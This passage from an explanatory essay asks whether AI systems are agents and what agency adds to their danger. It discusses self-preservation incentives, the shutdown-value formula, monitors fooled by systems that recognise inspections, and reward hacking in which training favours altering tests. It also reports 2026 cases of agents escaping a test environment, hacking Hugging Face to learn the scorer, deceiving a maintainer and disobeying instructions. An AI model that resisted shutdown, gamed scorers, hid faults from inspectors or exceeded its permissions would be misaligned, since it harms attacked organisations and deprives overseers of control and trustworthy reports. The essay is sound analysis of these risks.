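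The strictest account reserves agency for living things. In *Artificial intelligence is algorithmic mimicry*, the biologist Johannes Jaeger (2023) argues that organisms can set their own goals because they manufacture themselves, while an algorithm gets its target from outside. The cognitive scientist Ezequiel Di Paolo defends a similar view in Quanta Magazine, with a cell as the simplest example. A cell's chemical processes build its parts, including the membrane that encloses it. The cell must keep regulating what passes through the membrane to take in nutrients without falling apart. Things are good or bad for the cell because it can fail at this and die, whereas a language model's files stay the same whatever the model writes.

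| | Feedback loop | Best predicted by ascribing goals | Plans with awareness of power | Maintains itself |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thermostat | Yes | No, its mechanism predicts as well | No | No |
| Virus | Barely | The lineage, but not the particle | No | No |
| Chess program | Yes, through the board | Yes, during a game | It plans, but has no awareness of power | No |
| Base model | Only if a user or program responds | The character, but not the whole model | Unclear | No |
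| Model with tools | Yes | Often, during a task | Partly, in some tests | No |

Smallpox killed on an enormous scale, yet a virus has the weakest claim to agency after the thermostat. It fails the strictest test because it has no metabolism and needs a cell to build its copies. The larva of a sponge is harmless but has a much stronger claim. *Agency in Humans and AI* (Chai and Railton, 2025) describes how the larva swims towards light, dodges immediate threats and finds a place on a reef to settle, with only a precursor of a nervous system. Agency is therefore neither necessary nor sufficient for danger in general. But smallpox did not resist, scheme or seek power, and Boudry's argument concerns the particular danger of a machine that does.

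### An errand for a cup of coffee

The usual reply to Boudry is that a machine could protect itself without an animal's drives. Geoffrey Hinton told Quanta Magazine that any sufficiently intelligent agent that can create subgoals will realise it has to survive to achieve the goals people gave it. Melanie Mitchell called this a very old argument that rests on a mistaken idea of how intelligence works. If you ask someone to get you a cup of coffee, they don't start accumulating all the world's resources or making sure nobody can stop them. Mitchell cites the science fiction writer Ted Chiang, who suggests that people have modelled their fears of AI on large corporations, which pursue profit whatever the consequences.

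A small calculation shows what each of them has right. Suppose a machine cares only about finishing a task, and success is worth 1. Let p be its chance of success if nobody stops it, s the chance that somebody will, v the value it places on being stopped, and c the cost of making itself unstoppable. If it leaves things as they are, its prospects are worth (1 − s)p + sv. If it makes itself unstoppable, they are worth p − c. The gain from resisting is therefore

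s(p − v) − c.

If being stopped is worth nothing to the machine (v = 0), the gain from resisting, s(p − v), is positive whenever there is some chance of being stopped and some chance of success. Hinton is right that this holds for almost any goal. But for the coffee errand, the chance of being stopped, s, might be 0.001 and the chance of success otherwise, p, might be 0.99, so resisting gains less than 0.001 before counting its downsides. A person also cares about things like friends and a reputation, and fighting off interruptions would harm those by far more than that. For a year-long project with a 30% chance of cancellation and a 60% chance of success otherwise, the gain before downsides is 0.18. Mitchell's example is convincing for people with ordinary values running small errands, but much less convincing for a machine that has one large project and cares about little else.

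Replying to readers, Boudry points out that a chess engine pursues only checkmate but does nothing to avoid being shut down just before its winning move. The engine's model of the world contains only the board, with no off switch, so the engine in effect treats s as zero. The example is therefore weak evidence about a language model that has learned about off switches from its training text.

His better reply is that every objective should be conditional, so that the machine pursues it only until someone in authority says stop. In the formula, this means giving v a suitable value. If v is below p, the machine gains by preventing people from stopping it, and if v is above p, it gains by getting them to stop it, for instance by annoying its owner into cancelling the errand. Removing both incentives requires v to equal p, which is hard to arrange because p changes as the task goes well or badly.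 Engineers might manage this in a program they write by hand, but it is less clear that they can train it into a language model. An instruction in the prompt is a weak substitute. In the blackmail experiment, an explicit ban made Claude Opus 4 resort to blackmail less often but did not stop it.

The formula describes a machine that ranks its options by a single score, and language models may not work that way. Hinton's argument shows what such a machine would have reason to do, but we need evidence from actual language models to know whether they do the same.

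Di Paolo disagrees with Hinton for a different reason. In his view, a machine could care about its survival only if it had a body that could fail and whose parts depended on one another and on the outside world. He imagines a robot that learns skills by using them and loses them when it stops, but overheats if it does too much. If asked to do a job, it might suggest waiting until tomorrow. He says you probably couldn't send it to Mars, because it would tell you the trip was too risky and you should go instead. Gefter concludes that, on this view, survival has to be the core goal and can't be a subgoal.

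This seems right about caring but wrong about behaviour. Many robot vacuum cleaners return to their chargers when the battery runs low. Nobody thinks they care about existing, but they keep themselves running because a flat battery would leave the floor dirty. This shows that a machine can protect itself for the sake of a task. Hinton expects machines to discover this subgoal for themselves, but the vacuum cleaners aren't evidence of that, because their designers programmed the behaviour. They also differ from animals, which still want to live when a task is over, whereas a vacuum cleaner then has no further reason to stay charged.

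### When a character wants to survive

A language model could also protect itself without calculating that it needs to survive, because it is playing a character who would protect itself. Shanahan and colleagues write that a chatbot doesn't act "for itself", although it can play a character who does. They add that the difference between acting for itself and playing such a character starts to look "a little moot" once the chatbot's words affect the world through a user or an email account. Mitchell had the same practical concern about role-playing systems with access to a bank account.

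Boudry goes further and concedes a real danger that models will imitate self-preservation, because the people in their training text resist being killed. He wouldn't call this genuine self-preservation, but he accepts that it could be impossible to tell the two apart by behaviour, and he would support hard limits on AI systems that work alone for long periods without proper safeguards. He still denies that self-preservation becomes inevitable at some level of intelligence. His concession matters because the original argument was that a system that wants nothing won't resist, but such a system may well resist if it imitates people who want things.

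Carlsmith defines planning in a way that avoids most of this dispute. A system counts as planning if it does something close enough to planning that people can predict its behavior by assuming it plans. A system playing a character therefore qualifies if the character's pretended plans lead to the same actions as real ones.

Whether a system acts for itself or plays a character who does makes no practical difference to a single bank transfer, but it could make a large difference over a year. If the system is playing a character, deleting the transcript removes the character and its plans, unless it has saved notes elsewhere. People don't have this option against an animal, because a hungry fox that forgets where it found food yesterday is still hungry.

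### Neither tools nor agents

In *Risks Deriving from the Agential Profiles of Modern AI Systems*, the philosopher Barnaby Crook argues that modern AI systems are neither agents nor merely tools that resemble agents, and that this is itself a source of harm. He describes systems by how far they have each of eight properties: autonomy, goal-directedness, reflection on their own goals, internal coordination, a body, flexibility, learning, and consistency over time.

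His main example is the program that recommends the next video on a site like YouTube, trained by reinforcement learning to maximise the time people spend watching. It scores highly on goal-directedness because training shaped every part of it for that goal. It also learns fairly well and adapts closely to each user. But it has essentially no body, doesn't reflect on its goals and acts only when a user opens the site.

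People recognise agents largely by their bodies, by their ability to move on their own and by their consistent behaviour over time. A runner who meets a growling dog on a path slows down or takes another route. An opponent may also be difficult to deal with because it learns fast and pursues its goal flexibly, but these abilities are harder to see. The recommendation program has them without looking like an agent, so its users don't become cautious.

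Crook calls a system adversarial towards a person if it behaves as though it were maximising a score that depends on the person acting against their own considered goals. Roughly, an action x goes against a goal y if

P(y | x) < P(y | x′),

where x′ is a reasonable alternative. Suppose someone wants to be rested for work. If they watch another video, they have a 40% chance of being rested, and if they go to bed they have an 80% chance. A program that keeps them watching is adversarial on this definition, even if it contains no representation of sleep or work. Crook thinks such programs contribute to digital addiction partly because people don't recognise what they are dealing with.

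The recommendation program operates in a feedback loop, and its behaviour can be predicted well from its goal. It has no awareness of power and doesn't maintain itself, but it can still work against people's interests for years. Unlike a chatbot, it doesn't talk or predict text. Mitchell suspects that fluent language makes people attribute a survival instinct to chatbots. She says nobody worries that the video generator Sora will gather resources to make sure it can finish a video. People may therefore see too much agency in a language model during a conversation and too little when the same model is sorting invoices in the background.

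### What agency adds to danger

The contamination from a nuclear meltdown is hard to clean up, but as Carlsmith points out, it isn't trying to avoid being cleaned up. An opponent with goals can keep trying, change its methods in response to defences and hide what it is doing.

Persistence is dangerous mainly when it is combined with adaptation. Suppose a network's defences would stop nine out of ten methods of attack. An attacker who picks one method and repeats it 20 times still has only about a 10% chance of getting in, because a defence that stops a method once will usually stop it again. An attacker who tries 20 unrelated methods has a chance of 1 − 0.9²⁰, or about 88%. A virus combines persistence with adaptation over generations, and a model with tools can do so within an hour if it learns from its error messages.

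Chai and Railton list, among the capacities that make up agency, assigning expected values to possible actions and revising those expectations when the outcome is different. An agent with these capacities adapts as it acts, because even a failed attempt gives it information about the obstacle. This is both useful and risky because the agent makes choices that nobody reviews beforehand. A passenger in a driverless taxi, for example, wants to name a destination without specifying every turn, so the taxi has to choose the turns itself. People still set most of the final goals of today's AI agents, as Chai and Railton note, but agents can adapt even when they are free to choose only subgoals and plans.

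Concealment weakens a defence that Boudry and Carlsmith both rely on, that people will notice the problem and stop it. If each inspection has a 50% chance of catching an ordinary fault, five independent inspections will catch it 97% of the time. But if the faulty system recognises nine inspections out of ten and behaves well during those, each inspection has only a 5% chance of catching the fault, and five will catch it just 23% of the time. Camouflage also hides a moth, but its pattern is fixed for life, whereas a planner can choose what to hide depending on who is looking, as the dishonest car dealer did by telling each buyer a different lie.

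In July 2026, AI agents built on OpenAI's models showed some of these features together when they broke out of a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to the Effective Altruism Forum post *How on earth did OpenAI train a model that is more loyal*, investigators found that more than 1,000 agents were involved and that they unanimously decided not to tell a human. Rao's *Walter Mitty Effects in AI Incident* describes two opposing interpretations. Some people see the beginnings of a machine civilisation, in which agents formed institutions and sacrificed themselves for the group. Security sceptics see an ordinary failure involving exposed passwords, excessive privileges and badly isolated software.

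The sceptics' explanation accounts for how the agents got in, but not for why so many of them kept going or kept quiet, which defenders also need to know. Boudry stresses that there is no evidence of the agents resisting shutdown, and that the attack ended when Hugging Face's security team stepped in. If he is right, the agents seem to have had no concern for their own existence beyond the task, which supports part of his case. The incident would also show that a system can be persistent and secretive without such a concern. The agents were not base models, and *The Hugging Face Incident*, an essay in Astral Codex Ten, attributes their behaviour to goals that came from training for success at tasks.

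### Which harms need which kind of agency

Many serious harms require no agency in the machine. A hospital can follow a wrong dosing rule from a system that never acts, and a criminal can use a model's knowledge for their own aims. A break-in that continues for hours without human help requires a feedback loop and behaviour consistent enough that people could predict it by assuming the system has a goal. Permanently taking power from humanity while people fight back would probably require the machine, or a person directing it, to plan with an awareness of power. None of these harms requires self-maintenance in Jaeger's sense.

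Jaeger concludes that true agency is extremely unlikely to emerge from current AI methods, so discussions should focus on the dangers of today's narrow systems. He claims that living things cope with a large world of ill-defined problems, whereas algorithms exist in a small world where every problem is well defined. If this strictly limited AI systems, they would fail at any long campaign against people, who constantly create ill-defined problems for their opponents. But systems that break out of their tests and attack outside organisations are already operating beyond the problem they were given, so the limit is at least less strict than it sounds.

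His claim about where goals come from is less relevant to safety. Stuxnet damaged centrifuges even though its makers chose its target. Where goals come from would matter if AI systems started copying themselves outside anyone's control. Boudry accepts that millions of rounds of natural selection might then give them selfish drives, and he supports a ban on releasing AI agents that replicate themselves. Even then, they might not be living things in Jaeger's sense, since viruses have evolved for far longer without meeting his standard.

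Strict accounts of agency are more useful for deciding who is responsible for harm than for judging whether a system is dangerous. In *Agents without Agency*, Timaite and Castelle argue that agency is a status people grant in particular social settings, not a quantity inside a machine. They warn that describing AI models as agents can help companies shift blame for the harm their products do. That is a good reason for a court to be wary of the word. But a program that looks for another way in after a failed attempt will do so whether or not people call it an agent.

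Moral standing may also depend on the stricter accounts of agency. Carlsmith suggests that even planning and strategic awareness might give us reason for moral concern about a system. Di Paolo's robot would have a stronger claim to that concern because it would care about its own survival. It would therefore lose something if someone switched it off, unlike a chess program, even one about to win.

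## What reinforcement learning and tools add to prediction

Whether a language model pursues goals depends largely on what its training favours. Next-token prediction favours only good guesses about existing text. A guess changes neither the document nor what the model must predict next, so a pure predictor gains nothing during training by changing the world.

### Would a pure predictor steer?

In this debate, steering means choosing outputs for what they will bring about. Next-token training does not reward a model for steering its own later text toward what is easy to predict. If it did, the model's best strategy would be to write the same word forever, because the loss on each repetition would soon be close to zero.

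Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues (2023), in *Conditioning Predictive Models*, call a predictor "myopic" if it makes each output the best prediction available and never makes one worse so that later ones are easier. A myopic predictor would not turn the world into a supercomputer to improve its forecasts, unless it was predicting an agent that would. Hubinger and colleagues assume this property to see what follows from it. They also list other things a language model might be, from a loose collection of rules of thumb to a deceptive agent that wants power, although they think training on prediction is relatively unlikely to produce such an agent.

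Yudkowsky and Soares expect prediction alone to produce steering eventually. In the supplement to If Anyone Builds It, they argue that a model predicting a complicated world would need internal parts that steer its attention towards what is most relevant in each problem. This is plausible, because a model has limited computation for each token and will predict better if it uses that computation well. But steering attention need not affect the outside world, as when a reader decides which paragraph to reread. For prediction to lead to steering in the world, the parts that learned to direct computation would also have to start directing events outside the model. Nobody has shown that this is likely, or ruled it out.

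Yudkowsky and Soares also point out that the best way to predict something is often to make it happen, as when a scientist designs and runs an experiment. Unlike a scientist, a model learning from a fixed collection of text can't act on the world or see the result, so a change to its parameters that made it attempt an experiment would not lower its loss. Their example fits a predictor already operating in the world much better than one in training.

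In the simulator view of Shanahan and colleagues, the characters a model simulates do the steering, and the model itself need not steer. Someone who wants to predict a taxi's route has to work out where the driver is going, but doesn't have to want to go there. In the same way, a model could in principle become excellent at predicting people with goals without having a goal of its own. Training does not guarantee this outcome, because a model with its own goal might predict just as well, and so have the same loss, for as long as predicting well served that goal. Because Yudkowsky and Soares say only that steering would appear "eventually", its absence from today's base models would not refute them.

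### Asking for text that a hostile AI might write

A predictor can be hazardous even if it never steers events. Hubinger and colleagues consider using a powerful one to do research by giving it the opening of a research document to continue. The model would produce a likely continuation, which may not be the most useful one. When they gave a version of GPT-3.5 the title "A full solution to the AI alignment problem", it generated text saying there was no single solution. When they presented the same title as a technical report from the Alignment Research Center, it generated text claiming a full solution. The second prompt made a claim of success more likely to appear, but no more likely to be true.

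Asking a predictor for more impressive work also changes the likely author of the text it predicts. An exceptionally good game of chess recorded in 1990 was probably played by people, whereas one recorded in 2022 was almost certainly played by a computer. Similarly, a predictor prompted for a brilliant paper dated several years in the future might predict what an AI system would write, and that system might be hostile.

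The formula for characters shows how quickly this can happen. Suppose the model thinks that a hostile AI writes one in 1,000 papers on a subject and people write the rest. People produce a breakthrough in one paper in 10,000, and the hostile AI does so in half of its papers, perhaps as bait. Once the prompt says that the paper contains a breakthrough, the probability that the hostile AI wrote it is

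(0.001 × 0.5) / (0.001 × 0.5 + 0.999 × 0.0001) = 0.83.

In this example, which uses invented numbers, a hostile author is very unlikely to have written an ordinary paper but is the most likely author of an extraordinary one, even though the user asked only for good research.

GPT-3.5 gave a mild example of a model changing its prediction about who wrote a text. It wrote a bland article on the future of AI and ended by stating that "an AI writer" had written it. When asked for the author at the top of the page instead, it gave a human name. Hubinger and colleagues caution that this model had gone through post-training, which may have encouraged it to describe itself as an AI.

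How bad the consequences would be depends on the predictor's ability. A weak model's guess at what a superintelligent machine would write is limited by the model's own ability, just as a model can't play a better chemist than its knowledge allows. Hubinger and colleagues accept that the imitation would be inexact but think even a best guess could be dangerous. For planning purposes, they assume that reading such a text is always fatal. This is a cautious rule for engineers, but as a description of what would happen, it is much stronger than their argument supports.

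Current methods may not produce forecasts of the future at all. Informal tests suggested that GPT-3.5 tended to treat text with a future date as present-day fiction. That would make the problem less pressing for ordinary prompts but wouldn't remove it, because a predictor might also treat an astonishing document from the present as the work of a hidden AI.

One precaution is to request only text that people could plausibly have written, so that a human author remains the best explanation for it. Another is to describe a world in which nobody has built a powerful AI. This second precaution has limits, because a strange enough world may be less likely than one in which a hostile AI has faked the evidence.

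### Forecasts that make themselves true

A forecast can also change the outcome it predicts. Hubinger and colleagues give the example of a model that predicts a fall in share prices. Investors believe the forecast and sell, so prices fall.

A bank run shows how this affects a predictor's score. Suppose depositors read a forecast before deciding whether to withdraw their money. A forecast of 50% leaves the chance of a run at 50%. A forecast of 98% frightens enough people to make the chance 98%, and a forecast of 2% calms them enough to make it 2%. If p is the forecast and q is the actual chance, the expected loss is

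−q ln p − (1 − q) ln(1 − p).

The table compares this with the loss on old records of banks in similar trouble. Half of those banks suffered a run, and the model's forecasts cannot change the records.

| Forecast of a run | Expected loss on old records | Expected loss when depositors read the forecast |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 1.966 | 0.098 |
| 50% | 0.693 | 0.693 |
| 98% | 1.966 | 0.098 |

The 50% forecast is the best one on the old records, but the worst of the three once depositors react. A system rewarded for the accuracy of its published forecasts would do better by either causing or preventing the run than by leaving its chance at 50%. Both would score equally well, so the reward gives the system no reason to prefer preventing the run. Checking calibration would not reveal the problem, because the chance of a run ends up matching whichever forecast is published, which makes all three perfectly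 calibrated.

Depositors may not be able to protect themselves by ignoring bad news. Everyone would be better off if nobody withdrew, but a depositor who expects a run is better off withdrawing first. Hubinger and colleagues make the same point about shareholders. They also worry that, on a larger scale, a preference for predictability could lead a system to favor people's deaths, because living people are harder to predict than dead ones.

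We don't know whether a model trained on fixed text would behave like this. Its forecasts never influenced the training text, so it had no reason to learn to account for their influence. But it also had no reason to learn to ignore that influence, because training contained no case in which a forecast should have influenced events and didn't. What it does when people start acting on its forecasts therefore depends on how it generalises.

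People could introduce the incentive without meaning to. If a regulator tried ten forecasting models for a year and kept the one with the lowest loss, it would tend to keep one whose forecasts influenced depositors, even if none of the models intended anything. It would be safer to ask each model for the chance of a run if nobody saw its forecast, but the answers would be harder to check, because the forecasts that people did see would have affected what happened.

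### From likely text to text that succeeds

Reinforcement learning makes this kind of incentive part of training. Suppose a developer wants a model to repair faulty programs and has tests that a repaired program should pass. The model writes many attempts, one token at a time. A scorer runs the tests and gives each attempt 1 if it passes and 0 if it fails. The training procedure then adjusts the parameters to make the tokens in the successful attempts more likely and those in the failures less likely. The adjusted model makes new attempts, and the cycle repeats.

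Next-token training raises the probability of documents that somebody has already written. Reinforcement learning raises

the average of R(y), for texts y that the model itself writes,

where R(y) is the score. No existing document appears in this expression. A repair that no programmer has ever written can get full marks, and one that thousands have written can get nothing.

Suppose that 90% of a model's attempts to fix a faulty program use a common repair that doesn't work, 9% use an unusual repair that does, and 1% alter the tests so that the faulty program passes. In a simple version of reinforcement learning, the developer keeps only the attempts that passed and trains the model to imitate them. If it learns this perfectly, the next model will make the unusual repair 90% of the time and alter the tests 10% of the time. It will no longer produce the common repair, which used to be the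 likeliest text, because that repair failed the tests. Cheating becomes ten times as common, although the developer never intended to reward it, because the scorer checks only whether the tests pass. If a program can't be repaired, the only attempts that pass are those that alter the tests.

Training of this kind removes the two conditions that kept a pure predictor from benefiting by steering. First, the model's outputs now affect its later inputs, because it must continue its own text and, with tools, its commands can change the files and web pages it reads later. Second, its later success affects how training treats its earlier outputs, so a token near the start of an attempt can become more likely because of what it made possible thousands of tokens later.

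Yudkowsky and Soares give a small example of how training can steer a model away from the most likely text. ChatGPT may be able to predict that a dirty joke will end in a swear word, but it will often give the joke a different punchline because its training discouraged swearing. Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at OpenAI, argues that "just predicting the next word" no longer describes current systems, because developers also train them on whether their answers succeed.

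The trained model can still be called a predictor, but it now predicts successful attempts rather than all attempts. In the example of the faulty program, the new probabilities of 90% and 10% are exactly the original model's probabilities for the two methods, given that the attempt passed. Hubinger and colleagues think that many models with further training may still be predictors in roughly this sense, though they are unsure that this is the best way to understand them, particularly after reinforcement learning from human ratings.

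Even if they are right, the change matters for safety. Predicting what someone would write, given that it works, can produce very different text from predicting what someone would probably write. That text can include anything that works because of a flaw in the scorer. After many rounds of training, the model may also routinely do things that the original model would have done once in a million attempts.

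### Still one token at a time

People often reply to Adler, as one of Piper's readers did to her, that the model still produces one token at a time. This is true, and it limits what reinforcement learning can have added. The base model could have produced anything the trained model produces, with enough luck in sampling, because it gives every token some probability.

However, the base model can be extremely unlikely to write the same successful attempt as the trained model. Suppose the trained model writes a successful attempt of 1,000 tokens, and the base model gives each token half the probability that the trained model does. The base model is then 2¹⁰⁰⁰ times less likely to write that attempt, and 2¹⁰⁰⁰ has 302 digits. In practice, only the trained model will write it, even though both systems choose one token at a time.

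The reply also says nothing about why a token is likely. For any way of producing text, the probability of a whole passage is

P(t₁) × P(t₂ | t₁) × P(t₃ | t₁, t₂) × …,

where t₁, t₂ and t₃ are its successive tokens. This holds for a parrot, a base model and a general writing orders to an army. A person who types a letter of resignation also produces it one character at a time, and nobody concludes that the person hadn't decided to resign. Producing text in sequence is compatible with having a plan for it and with having none.

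A language model can affect the world only through text that a person reads or a program executes, so engineers can have that program record each command, delay it or refuse to run it. These controls protect against harm only if people use them, and a long-running agent may issue thousands of commands while nobody is watching.

### What agents did in 2026

In 2026, several AI companies and testers discovered what their agents had been doing while no one was watching. The largest known case is the July attack on Hugging Face by agents running on OpenAI's models. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) give the fullest outside account in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. Two of them work for METR, which tests AI systems, and the third works for Redwood Research, an AI safety group.

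OpenAI had given the agents cybersecurity exercises and meant to keep the agents isolated from one another. About 1,200 of them found a way to communicate and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 joined the attack. The exercises required the agents to use one specified weakness in each target, but the designers estimated that 30% to 40% of the exercises could not be solved that way. Many agents concluded that their exercise was impossible and looked for a way to get a passing score anyway.

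That search led to the attack on Hugging Face. Wijk and colleagues found that the agents mainly wanted to learn how the evaluation's scorer worked. They had an AI system classify the reasons that 100 agents gave for joining during the busiest hour. It classified 97 as interested in the scorer, 89 as interested in solutions or other agents' attempts, and 21 as wanting to help other agents. Learning about the scorer was the main motive for about 60. The investigators didn't have time to check these classifications carefully.

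The agents believed that the scorer would read their records and reject answers obtained in a forbidden way, and they attacked a real company to get past this check. The scorer OpenAI was using did not check for this.

The agents often recognised that the attack was outside their task, and some questioned whether it was ethical. One wrote, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." At least one declined to take part, and another vetoed a proposal to email a researcher because it considered this manipulative. The investigators found only three to six agents that considered alerting a human, and none did. Most of the agents stopped running the day before Hugging Face's security team stepped in, probably because some outside process shut them down, so Boudry's claim that the team's intervention ended the attack needs qualification.

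In the UK AI Security Institute's cyber security challenge later that month, the institute counted 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 runs. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them across its 43 runs, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two, both in one of its 35 runs. The five other models took none in their 44 runs. These figures are a poor guide to how often each model misbehaves, because a single agent took most of the actions in one long effort.

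In the most serious case, that agent tried to deceive the maintainer of a public software project into accepting harmful code. The maintainer refused, and the institute found no evidence that harm resulted. Scientific American reports that the institute considered this its clearest example of an AI agent using sustained, potentially deceptive behaviour against a real person without being specifically told to.

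More cases emerged in the autumn. Financiarul's *OpenAI raportează patru incidente cu agenți AI* (2026), a Romanian article based partly on reporting by Fortune, counts 19 incidents on OpenAI's disclosure page, the latest from 6 October. In one, an agent used a stranger's cryptocurrency wallet to pay for something it needed. In another, an agent took 24 years of hospital bed data from a government website that had initially refused its request. *AI Agents Filed False Murder Tip, Broke Rules* (Cross, 2026) reports that Anthropic disclosed on 9 October that its agents had sent Philadelphia police a false tip about a murder and submitted a federal form after being told not to.

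On 15 October, India's computer emergency agency warned about AI agents that had reached business records at Indian organisations. According to The Indian Express' *IT, finance firms among targets of rogue Anthropic, OpenAI agents*, none of those organisations had noticed the intrusions, which the AI developers found during internal reviews.

By late November the incidents were affecting companies that had not been attacked. Business Standard's *US banks tighten AI-agent controls after models bypass safety safeguards* (2026), a Reuters report from 23 November, says banks are limiting what their own agents can access and how long they can work, and withholding passwords from them. These measures restrict the model's tools without changing the model, which is sensible when nobody is sure why the agents misbehaved.

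### A villain, a score or a task?

The agents may have acted this way because they were playing villains, because they were seeking the kind of reward that training had taught them to get, or simply because they were trying to finish the task.

The explanation that the agents were playing villains fits the evidence worst. The agents that attacked Hugging Face wrote about scorers and impossible exercises, and the investigators did not list a wish to do harm among their motives. One agent also vetoed a manipulative email, which is not how a film villain behaves. Role-play may still explain some of what happened. Over 90% of the agents active on the message board around the peak of the attack quickly joined in. When a model's text is full of colleagues enthusiastically working on a break-in, the likely next entry is an offer to help. The agents would then have been playing eager team members,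 with effects no less harmful.

Plain task pursuit fits the British case best. The AI Security Institute concludes that the agent acted "to complete the task it had been set", and that deception was a by-product. Its instructions did not forbid deceiving people, and in a number of runs a mistake in the prompt led it to believe that the challenge had no permitted solution. But the same kind of behaviour occurred in some runs where the agent had what it needed, so the mistake doesn't fully explain it. The institute can't yet tell how far the agent thought the people it deceived were fictional. Schneier (2026), in *More Incidents of AIs Going Rogue in Cybersecurity Challenges*, calls this kind of task pursuit "genie behavior", after spirits that grant wishes in ways the wisher never intended. Paul Cragg, a technology executive quoted in ITPro's *After recent hacks, enterprises need to gain control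 of their own AI*, says that such systems optimise for completing the task and don't reliably understand limits that a human employee would take for granted.

Task pursuit describes the Hugging Face attack less naturally. The task was to exploit a particular weakness, and according to the instructions, other approaches would fail. An agent devoted to that task would have reported that it couldn't be done. These agents instead worked toward a passing score, an aim that reinforcement learning on test scores could easily produce. In the example of the faulty program, if the repair is impossible, training rewards only the attempts that fool the scorer.

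According to Financiarul, the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio has proposed this as a cause, suspecting that the graders in OpenAI's training rewarded successful cheating because they failed to detect it. The hospital case shows how that could happen. Another AI model graded the agent's answers and marked some as correct without consistently flagging how the agent had obtained them. The article doesn't establish that those marks influenced a later model.

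The main difficulty for a simple reward-seeking explanation is that some agents volunteered for experiments that would probably end their own run in failure but give the others useful information. An agent that cared only about its own score would have let another go first. Several volunteers believed they had already spoiled their chances and had little to lose, which makes the sacrifice less surprising. But at least two of them hesitated to give up their remaining budget, and went ahead only after other agents pressed them. One OpenAI researcher noted that the agents had been trained to collaborate in certain cases, which might explain the volunteering. Training can strengthen habits of both helping other agents and getting high scores, and both can influence an agent at the same time.

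So far these are inferences from what the agents did and wrote. The investigation by Wijk and colleagues did not cover how training produced the behaviour. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR wants outsiders to examine, among other questions, whether particular reinforcement learning runs had strengthened the misbehaviour. To distinguish between the explanations, a developer could give the same impossible exercise to copies of a model at different stages of training, and tell some copies that nobody would score them. When told this, an agent whose goal was to pass should stop focusing on the scorer, while one whose goal was to finish the exercise should keep trying.

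We can learn very little about prediction alone from the incidents, because the publicly released models involved had all gone through post-training, and the agents had tools and, in some cases, days to work. The incidents show that a system can attack real organisations even if all it does is produce one token after another, but not that it could have learned to do so from next-token prediction alone.

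A direct test would put a base model in a sealed copy of the same exercise, with the same tools and a prompt written as the record of an agent at work. The model might continue the record competently for a while, and if the record already showed the agent cheating, the model might well continue the cheating too. Its training would not have specifically favored persisting after the twentieth failure, because records of people giving up are also likely text.
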